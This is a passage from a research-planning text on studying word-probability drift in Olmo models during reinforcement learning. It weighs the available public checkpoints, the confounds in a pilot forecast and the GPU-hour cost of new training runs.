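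| Math-Models | OLMo-2 1B at 15 points in pretraining | A model from each stage, including reinforcement learning | Small, and trained only on mathematics |

The last release, pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models*, could instead help show whether a word's probability at different points in pretraining affects how far the word drifts later.

The RL-Zero models are the most useful for a forecast. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B Think learned from examples by two teacher models before its reinforcement learning, so any odd words might come from those examples. The Think model's reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so there was at least room for drift. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists RL-Zero models for mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mixture.

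These allow a pilot study without any new training. A researcher could fit the regression on the mathematics run and forecast which words drift in the code run, using the mathematics list as a baseline. But if the forecast failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the change of task or chance was responsible, because the two runs differ in both.

The public checkpoints cover only two families, Olmo and Qwen, so a general claim would require new training runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate that their runs took about 2,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, eight seeds in each of five families would take 80,000 GPU-hours, although models as small as Sullivan and Koller's should need far fewer.
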